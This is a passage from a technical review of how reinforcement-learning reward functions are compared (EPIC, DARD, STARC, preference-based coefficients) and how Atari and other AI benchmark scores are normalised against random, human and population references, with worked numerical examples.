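Another approach compares behaviour instead of parameters. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, point out that a heavier load and higher friction can both appear to a robot as resistance to acceleration, so two machines with quite different parameters may need the same response. In their theory, two decision processes are close if, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most a small amount. This measure needs no choice of groups. However, if the machines involve no chance, even a tiny difference in the next position means that the two predictions don't overlap, and the distance is then at its maximum of 1.

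A dimensionless controller needs the current values of the context to compute its scaling factors, which Charvet and colleagues name as the main weakness of their method. When a robot picks up an unknown load, for example, its total mass is no longer known. Xu and colleagues address this problem with a network that infers a summary of the physics from the robot's recent movements. Training the network requires only a record of which recordings come from the same physical setting, not the values of mass or friction. On simulated robots, it outperformed methods that rely on listed parameters when conditions changed severely, including changes in quantities that nobody had modelled. Transfer with this network is not exact, whereas rescaling between similar machines loses no reward. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss, and this limit shrinks as the network's summaries become smoother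 and more consistent.

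## Comparing reward functions whose scale is arbitrary

The inputs and outputs of a robot controller have physical units, and Girard could express even the designer's penalty weight as a torque. But most reward functions are measured in points, and nothing in physics fixes the size of a point, so it is hard to say how far apart two reward functions are.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ordinary distance between two reward functions, the root of their average squared difference, does not show how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive number can move it as far from the original as we like without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function whose values are all near zero is close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

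Engineers often train reward functions on human judgements or demonstrations instead of writing them by hand. They usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this check fails. Policy training may go wrong even when the reward is right, or the test may not reveal an error in the reward. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

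### Changes that preserve the order of policies

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves the order of policies, just as doubling them did for the delivery robot. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, also preserves the order, though the reason is less obvious. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each reward, where the designer is free to choose the potential Φ. Designers use it to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot extra reward whenever it gets closer to its goal.

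Suppose the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

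In a task with episodes, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, so designers have to set the potential to zero wherever an episode can end. The same condition explains why a bonus of 1 point per step changed the delivery robot's best route. In an endless task with discounting, adding c to every reward is shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. That potential is not zero at the end of an episode, so adding c can change which route is best when routes differ in length.

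A third change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, and it preserves the order of policies only in a given environment. Suppose the robot gets 10 points when it crosses the yard and nothing when it gets stuck, which happens one time in ten. A reward of 9 points for every attempt, successful or not, has the same average, so every policy keeps its expected return. If the yard becomes more dangerous and the robot gets stuck half the time, the first reward averages 5 points per attempt and the second still averages 9. Rewards for transitions that never occur can take any value because they don't affect the average. According to a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use, two reward functions order all policies of an environment identically exactly when they differ by positive scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution.

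Shaping is the only addition that is safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward and some transition probabilities. Their proof allowed for every transition, even a robot jumping across the room. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the same result when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that can follow the current one. For example, a designer who knows that a robot moves on a grid, but not where the walls are, still has no safe addition other than shaping.

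Jenner and colleagues also compare shaping with gauge transformations in physics. In classical mechanics, the Lagrangian is a function that assigns a number to each moment of a motion. Its total over time is called the action, which is unrelated to an agent's actions. A system follows a path for which small changes of path leave the action unchanged. A gauge transformation adds the time derivative of a function of position and time to the Lagrangian. This changes the action only by an amount fixed by the two end points, so the system still follows the same path. The Lagrangian corresponds to the reward, the action to the return and the gauge transformation to shaping. The match is imperfect because agents act in separate steps and chance is often involved.

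Physicists often agree on one representative of each family of equivalent descriptions, which they call fixing the gauge. Jenner and colleagues do the same with rewards, picking from each family of equivalent reward functions the one with the smallest sum of squares.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues had already used this idea for a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

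C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E denotes an average, and the capital letters denote states and actions drawn at random from distributions the evaluator chooses. The formula adds the average reward for leaving the next state, discounted once, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the present state. The last term is a constant. If a designer raises the potential of the present state by 1, R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, but so does the average the formula subtracts, so the change cancels. The potential of the next state cancels in the same way.

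The second step removes the scale. It computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, and 1 if one standardised reward is a negative multiple of the other.

A small example shows both steps. A robot moves between a depot and a customer, and each turn it can stay or go to the other place. The discount factor is 0.5. The first reward function gives 1 point for each trip from the depot to the customer. The second is five times the first plus shaping, with a potential of 0 at the depot and 10 at the customer, so it gives 5 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 10 points for the same trip. The averages in the first step weight both places equally.

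| Move | First reward | Second reward | First, standardised | Second, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −1.875 |
| Depot to customer | 1 | 10 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | −10 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Stay at the customer | 0 | −5 | −0.125 | −0.625 |

Each number in the last column is five times the number beside it, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. The ordinary distance between the two original rewards is 7.2 points. By that measure the first reward and its negative are only 1 point apart, although their EPIC distance is 1, the largest possible. The returns under the two rewards also differ only by a factor of five. Starting from the depot, staying put earns 0 points under both rewards, going to the customer and remaining there earns 1 under the first and 5 under the second, and shuttling back and forth earns 1.33 under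 the first and 6.67 under the second.

Both steps are necessary. If we skip the first and correlate the original rewards, the distance is about 0.25.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task in which a point moves along a line towards a target. For pairs of equivalent rewards, the estimated distance was below 0.001. A simpler method, which correlates the returns of whole episodes, gave 0.56 for one such pair because the episodes began in different places. In a grid of nine cells, two other rewards had the same best policy as long as every move succeeded, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. When moves could slip sideways, only one of these rewards made a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

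They also trained four reward functions in a maze. One learned from reward labels and another from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Their distances from the true reward were 0.036 and 0.069, and policies trained on them earned −5.5 and −5.6 points, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. The other two learned from expert demonstrations. Their distances were 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned −27.3 and −30.7. The same two groups appeared when the researchers moved the wall of the maze and trained new policies. However, because the four rewards fell into two widely separated groups, the experiment shows little about how well EPIC distinguishes a good reward from a slightly better one.

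Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. The limit is the EPIC distance multiplied by 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the true reward, where K measures how poorly the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies produce. With equal weight on every transition, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the multiplier can reach 64 million times the size of the true reward. The limit is then useful in practice only for distances very close to zero.

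### The choice of transitions

EPIC removes the arbitrary scale of the reward, but the evaluator must make a new arbitrary choice, a distribution over states, actions and transitions. Equivalent rewards have distance 0 whatever the evaluator chooses, but other distances depend on the choice. Suppose a third reward gives the robot 1 point for each trip back to the depot. Its distance from the first reward is 0.45 if the correlation gives all four moves equal weight, and 0.33 if nine tenths of the weight falls on moves that begin at the depot. Similarly, the distance between machines in the previous section was the same for every choice of groups only when it was zero.

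When states are continuous, what counts as giving them equal weight depends on how one describes them, as Jenner and colleagues note. If a vehicle's speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second and the evaluator spreads the weight evenly over speeds, half of it lies below 5 metres per second, but only a quarter does if the evaluator spreads it evenly over kinetic energies. The description also matters with a finite list of actions, since an action that appears twice gets twice the weight.

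To test how much the choice of transitions can matter, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward in the maze except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly, scoring −30.4 points. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a policy that acted at random, which rarely reached the spot, and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions. The distance was large, at 0.40, only on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which got round the wall and then wandered off.

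By contrast, changing the distribution altered the distances for the four learned rewards by less than a factor of two and did not change their order. EPIC is therefore fairly stable for ordinary errors but is unlikely to detect a flaw that affects only transitions outside the chosen distribution. Watching a trained policy has the same weakness if the test never leads the policy to those transitions.

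### DARD

EPIC's averages combine any state with any other, including pairs that can never follow each other. A learned reward function has seen no examples of such transitions, so its values there are close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions:

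C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and the second step is the same as in EPIC.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. A reward function learned from labels produced good policies, with an average return of 12.0 against 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0.028 under DARD and 0.69 under EPIC. In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82.3 points, and those trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, with distances of 0.182 for labels and 0.165 for comparisons. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were close despite the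 large difference in performance.

Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, as happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. The differences DARD compares are then so small that noise in the learned reward drowns them out. So a designer who shortens the time step can make DARD less reliable without changing the task.

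Skalse and colleagues object that rewards for impossible transitions can affect DARD. Their counterexample has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible transition and differ only on the impossible ones. Every policy has a return of 0 under both, so the two reward functions are equivalent, but the DARD distance between them is greater than zero.

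The counterexample relies on a version of DARD that draws the two ends of each transition independently, so that impossible transitions enter the correlation. Wulfe and colleagues draw the two ends together. If all the transitions they draw can occur, both standardised rewards in the example are zero everywhere and the correlation is undefined. The objection still partly holds, because in the last term of the formula S″ can follow s′ but may not be able to follow S′. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that this term uses some unrealistic transitions.

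### STARC

Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper, is also an author of *STARC*, which replaces EPIC with a family of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison metrics. They involve three steps. The first removes both shaping and redistribution, for example with the formula

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The second step divides the result by its own size, for example the root of its sum of squares, unless it is zero everywhere. The third measures an ordinary distance between the two results. In the example of the depot and the customer, the first step gives the same four numbers as EPIC's, because an agent that acts at random is equally likely to go to either place.

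A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the environment identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove limits on regret in both directions. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the first reward, and suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the second reward. The loss under the first reward is then at most

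J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where d is the STARC distance, U is a positive constant, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For a smaller positive constant L, there is always some pair of such policies whose loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

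Dividing the loss by the gap between the best and worst policies' rewards gives a dimensionless number that neither scaling nor shaping can change. EPIC's limit instead compares the loss with the size of the reward. If every policy earns between 1,000 and 1,001 points, a loss of 0.9 points is tiny compared with the rewards, but it is 90 percent of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no upper limit of the STARC kind and no lower limit.

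The researchers compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that also used the L2 norm (the square root of summed squares). Switching the STARC distance to the L1 norm, which sums absolute values, raised its correlation to 0.873. The choice of how to measure size and distance matters far more for EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.052 when the researchers combined its first step with measures based on the largest single reward.

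Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples in a larger environment, a simulated robot arm. The distance should be 0 for equivalent rewards and 2 for opposite ones. The estimated distances from the true reward were 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for its negative. These estimates are in the right order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the two rewards were equivalent. The researchers attribute the error to sampling noise.

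The constants U and L depend on the environment, so a STARC distance of 0.2 in one environment may not mean the same in another. STARC also treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by redistribution. The two rewards for crossing the yard differ in this way, but they stop being equivalent once the yard becomes more dangerous. An evaluator who knows where the agent will work can compute STARC for that environment. If the environment is uncertain, EPIC's stricter equivalence is safer, but it relies on rewards for transitions that may never occur.

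### Comparing orders of preference

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward function for comparison, and outside experiments nobody has the true one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's ranking instead. The person ranks some trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the evaluator ranks the same items by expected return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is then

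(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X the number tied only in the reward's ranking and Y the number tied only in the person's. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In one example, a car earns 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a one-in-ten chance of a crash averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options, from highest to lowest reward, are the successful drive, the risky drive, staying parked and the crash. If the person disagrees only about the risky drive and staying parked, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and Kendall's rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

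Scaling the reward never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in endless tasks, shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged exactly when the two trajectories in every comparison have the same starting state, or the same distribution of starting states. In the depot example, different starting states can reverse the ranking. A robot that stays at the depot earns 0 points under both rewards. A robot that starts at the customer and shuttles back and forth earns 0.67 under the first reward, so it ranks higher, but −6.67 under the second, so it ranks lower, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state.

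In a test of the coefficient, 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that must find food and water in a small grid. They chose the one that led to better policies 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with an additional chart. Their average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart as well. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the measurement excludes the time needed to produce a ranking.

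The researchers took the preferences in this study from a ranking of 12 trajectories by the time the agent spent without hunger, not from a human expert. They later used the same measure to judge the policies. The study therefore shows that a score based on accurate preferences helps people choose, but it did not test the harder task of getting accurate preferences from people.

The coefficient also does not measure how serious a disagreement is. Suppose another reward function for the car ranks staying parked above even a certain success, but otherwise matches the person's ranking. It also scores 0.67, although it leads to a car that never leaves its parking space, while the earlier reward function leads to a car that accepts a one-in-ten risk of a crash.

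### What human judgements reveal about scale

People's judgements may not determine the scale of a reward function learned from them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Watching an agent that always acts optimally shows only which actions are best. If people compare trajectories without error, the data give only the order of the trajectories, so the scale remains undetermined.

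Mistakes can supply the missing information. A common model assumes that a person prefers the second of two trajectories with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how consistent the person is. Close calls then produce more errors than clear ones, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between all trajectories that can occur from the starting states, fix the reward up to unreachable transitions and shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The scale is no longer free.

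In the formula, the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in return, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. This product is dimensionless and expresses the difference in units of 1/β points, the difference that the person judges correctly about 73 percent of the time. A less consistent person has a larger unit, so 3 units from one person need not mean the same as 3 units from another. The result also depends on the exact form of the errors, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour to be free of error.

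A reward function that fits one environment perfectly can still be useless in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by redistribution, the learned reward can have any average value in the second environment for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Demonstrations have this limitation under every model of behaviour the paper studies. In the yard example, demonstrations cannot show whether the designer rewards arrivals or attempts.

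### Rewards and harms

Two reward functions can be close in EPIC distance and still differ on whether a serious risk is worth taking. Suppose the penalty for a crash in the car example is 100 points instead of 50. The risky drive is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 point, so staying parked is better. But if we treat success, parking and crashing as single steps with equal weight and no later rewards, the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.037. In the maze, the best learned reward was about that far from the true reward.

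The regret is also small. If the car can stay parked, take the risky drive or crash on purpose, the returns under the higher penalty run from 0 to −100 points. A car that takes the risky drive crashes one time in ten but loses only 1 point on average, or 1 percent of that range. These distances measure lost reward, so they weight a crash only as heavily as the reward function does.

In this example the crash penalty is part of the reward function, so scaling changes reward and penalty together. The scale matters more when the evaluator measures harm separately. Suppose one policy earns 10 points per shift and causes 0.1 injuries on average, while another earns 6 points and causes none. If the evaluator subtracts 50 points per injury, the totals are 5 and 6, and the safe policy scores higher. If a designer multiplies the reward by 5 and the evaluator keeps the same weight, the totals are 45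 and 30, and the dangerous policy scores higher, even though the EPIC distance between the original and rescaled reward functions is zero.

Shaping causes no such problem, because it shifts both totals by the same amount when the policies start from the same states. An evaluator who wants to weigh reward against harm can therefore apply only EPIC's first step. In the depot example, the two standardised rewards then differ by 1.12 points instead of zero, entirely because of the factor of five.

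## Game scores measured against random and human play

The STARC bound expresses a loss of reward as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In most video games, nobody knows either return. Researchers therefore use the gap between the scores of a human player and a program that presses buttons at random, which they can observe.

Much of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets an agent play dozens of Atari 2600 games. Each game has its own point scale, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects the games with the largest numbers. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software, first tried dividing each score by the absolute value of the average score from random play. Random play scores close to 0 in the game Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 points turned into thousands. The result also changed if a game started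 its count at a different number.

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used two reference points to judge DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that learned to play these games from the screen. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives their formula, in which random play counts as 0 percent and a professional games tester as 100 percent:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

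Write A, R and H for the three scores. If a designer multiplies every score by a positive number a and adds b, the formula becomes

If A, R and H are the scores of the AI, random play and human play in the same game, the normalised score is (A − R) ÷ (H − R). Multiplying every score by a nonzero constant a and adding a constant b doesn't change the result, because (aA + b − aR − b) ÷ (aH + b − aR − b) = a(A − R) ÷ [a(H − R)] = (A − R) ÷ (H − R).

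Multiplying every score by the same positive constant or adding the same constant to every score leaves the number unchanged, so it is safe for interval scales. The added constant must be the same for the AI, the random player and the human. A bonus for every second of survival would not cancel, because better players usually survive longer.

Human-normalised scores use the gap between human and random play as their unit, and that gap varies enormously between games. The table shows six games' 2015 reference scores, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses. The last column comes from *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which averaged the human-normalised scores of four learning agents.

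| Game | Random | Human | One unit (the gap) | Average of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 635% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 125% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 103% |
| Krull | 1,598.0 | 2,665.5 | 1,067.5 | 533% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 41,986.3 | 1.4% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 3.2% |

In Boxing, 635 percent means about 76 points more than random play. If the tester had beaten random play by 72 points instead of 12, the same agents would have scored 106 percent. The highest possible percentage also differs between games. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so no agent can exceed 118 percent. In Boxing, a knockout counts as 100 points, which gives about 830 percent.

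### Averages that depend on the tester

Researchers usually average the normalised scores over all games, and the choice of human tester can change which agent has the higher average. Suppose random play scores 0 in two games and the tester scores 100 points in each. Agent A scores 500 points in the first game and 50 in the second, so its normalised scores are 500 and 50 percent. Agent B's are 100 and 300 percent. A has the higher mean, 275 percent against 200. If a better tester scores 500 points in the first game, the gap between random and human play there becomes five times as large. With both agents playing as before, A falls to 100 percent in that game and B to 20 percent, so B now has the higher mean, 160 percent against 75.

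The table repeats the comparison with other ways of averaging. All numbers are percentages.

| Averaging rule | A, first tester | B, first tester | A, better tester | B, better tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 275 | 200 | 75 | 160 |
| Mean, each score capped at 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 91 | 150 | 67 | 38 |
| Geometric mean | 158 | 173 | 71 | 77 |

*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is one of the papers that use the capped score, which stops a few very high scores from dominating the average. The harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, gives most weight to low scores. In this example, both rules rank B first with the original tester and A first with the better tester, whereas the ordinary mean ranks A first with the original tester and B first with the better one.

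The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, ranks B first with either tester. Switching to the better tester divides both agents' scores in the first game by five, so both geometric means are divided by √5. But an agent no better than random play in one game gets a geometric mean of 0, however well it does in the other. If it does worse than random play in one of the two games, the product is negative and has no real square root. Negative scores do occur, as human-normalised scores ranged from −0.08 to 8.3 among the existing methods that Lim and colleagues examined.

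The geometric mean removes the effect of the choice of unit, but it still depends on which score counts as zero. If random play had scored 50 points in the first game, with the original tester still at 100, A would score 900 percent in that game and B 100 percent. A would then lead on the geometric mean by 212 percent to 173.

Counting the games in which each agent beats the other avoids the need for reference points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* includes such a comparison, in which an agent called BASS did significantly better than one called DISCO in 48 games and worse in 5. Rescaling any game's scores does not change this count. However, the count treats a narrow win the same as a huge one, and it gives a tie in the example above.

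### Testers, time limits and clipped rewards

The 2012 paper already gave two reasons to doubt human scores. People often play without trying to maximise their points, and they bring knowledge that an agent lacks. A tester's score is also far below the best human scores. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected the world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the records had a median of 4,400 percent and a mean of 99,300 percent. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200 percent. When the researchers set the world record as 100 percent instead, Rainbow's median was 4.2 percent, and the agent beat the record in only two games.

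Scores also depend on the time limit for an episode, which some papers set at 5 minutes of play and others at 30. In easy games such as Atlantis the agent never loses, so its score is about six times as high with the longer limit. If the human reference stays fixed, the human-normalised score rises by nearly as much. Many human record scores took several hours of play. Rainbow's mean score measured against these records rose from 14.9 percent with a 5-minute limit to 17.1 percent with 30 minutes and 24.5 percent with no limit. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no time limit, but they stop any episode that goes 5 minutes without a reward, because a software fault can freeze Battle Zone forever.

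Other rules differed between papers too. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented how much evaluation methods had diverged and introduced "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. This prevents an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves. The paper also recommended letting agents choose from all 18 of the console's actions, which affects random play too, and giving them no signal when they lose a life. Under these rules, Rainbow's median score against the records fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. That drop is almost as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

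Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which let them use one set of learning parameters for all games. Unlike a change of unit, clipping alters the task. An agent with time to hit either one target worth 200 points or two worth 10 points each would learn to hit the two 10-point targets. The published score still uses the actual points. Researchers have continued to clip rewards, and an agent built by Lim and colleagues learns from rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

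### The interquartile mean

The first Atari comparisons showed that a single game could dominate the mean, so many researchers switched to the median. But an agent can score zero in almost half the games without lowering its median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that a researcher can also raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the games where its scores are near the median.

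Chance also makes scores unreliable, because most researchers can do only a few training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They drew small samples from their 100 runs and found that the published medians of some algorithms were far too high or too low. The medians from two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by as much as 20 percent, even with 100 runs in each. Some papers had also reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end, which made the algorithm CURL look better than DER, although DER was probably stronger.

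Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs and games. For the eight scores 0, 20, 40, 80, 100, 150, 300 and 900 percent, the mean is 199 percent, the median 90 percent and the interquartile mean 92.5 percent. The interquartile mean varies less from sample to sample than the median does. They also recommend a 95 percent confidence interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the runs of each game.

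This addresses the statistical problem, but the averaged scores and the choice of which to discard still depend on the tester. Lim and colleagues object that the interquartile mean can drop entire games. They split the 26 games into two halves, according to whether the four earlier agents averaged more than 75 percent of the human score. DIAMOND had the best overall mean (146 percent), but it did 21 times as well on the half where the earlier agents scored higher as on the other half. On that other half, it was the worst of the agents compared. None of the usual averages showed this. Lim and colleagues propose taking the mean within each half and then the harmonic mean of the two results.

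Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to the games, since those in the harder half have more actions and more shooting. The Boxing example suggests that the tester's play also contributes. A game can be in the easier half because the agents play it well or because the tester played it badly, and a reader can't tell which from the normalised score.

Current papers mostly follow Agarwal and colleagues. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores with 95 percent confidence intervals. The human reference scores still come from mixed sources. *ANO* (2026) takes most of them from 2015, but those for three further games come from another paper, which gives the round numbers 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000. In simulated robot tasks, *ANO* sets 100 percent at a trained agent's score, so a better reference agent would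 lower the other agents' percentages. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) also uses a trained agent as the reference for some of its Atari results.

### Levels based on the world's population

General AI systems answer questions from many fields, and "human level" then depends on which people took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, replace the single tester with the world's population. If a fraction p of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

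L = −log_B(p).

If the base B is 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can answer is at level 3. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same number, so the base works as a unit.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the team asked language models to estimate p. The prompt contained the question, the test-takers' success rate, and descriptions of the test-takers and the world's population. The data came from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR.

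To check the method, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the whole sample's rate, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the average error was 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the uncorrected subgroup rate, so the models helped. On TIMSS, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates there correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the uncorrected subgroup rates, so the correction appears to have made the estimates worse. Even the ICAR result only tests extrapolation from a subgroup to a sample that contains it. Extrapolating from a sample to all of humanity is a much larger step, and no true rates exist to check it.

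The team then tested an existing set of scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model follows written descriptions to rate how much of each a question demands, from level 0 to level 5 or more. The designers had assumed that each step up makes success about ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues plotted the estimated difficulty against the rated level and used the slope to calculate the actual factor, called the base. It was about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a question involves), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Going up two levels therefore makes success about 1,000 times rarer for volume but only 26 times rarer for knowledge, so a system at level 3 on both scales is not equally exceptional on both. For comprehension and for spatial reasoning the base was about 1, which means that higher levels were hardly any harder for people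 and that these scales have no usable unit yet.

Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale, but they use two formulas that differ by half a level. One of them puts a question that everyone can answer at level 0.5 instead of 0. The difference doesn't affect the slopes, but "twice the level" has no fixed meaning until one formula is chosen. The scale also has an upper limit, because human success rates can't distinguish the difficulty of questions that nobody can answer. With about eight billion people and a base of 10, that limit is level 9.9, where exactly one person can answer the question.

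### The C-test and its reference machines

In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the population scales, proposes a test whose unit does not depend on human scores. The task is to continue a sequence such as "H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N", which lists the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. He measures a sequence's difficulty by how much help a fixed language model, the reference machine, needs to continue it.

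The measure adapts Levin complexity, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. Here the "program" is a hint in ordinary English. The lower the probability the reference machine assigns to a hint after processing the sequence, the more bits the hint counts for. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts for 10 bits. If the machine then produces 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in reaching the answer, that adds log₂ 256 = 8 bits, for a total of 18. The difficulty is the lowest total among the hints that work. Each further bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the answer. Finding the hint with the lowest total is not feasible in general, so the test uses the lowest total its own search finds.

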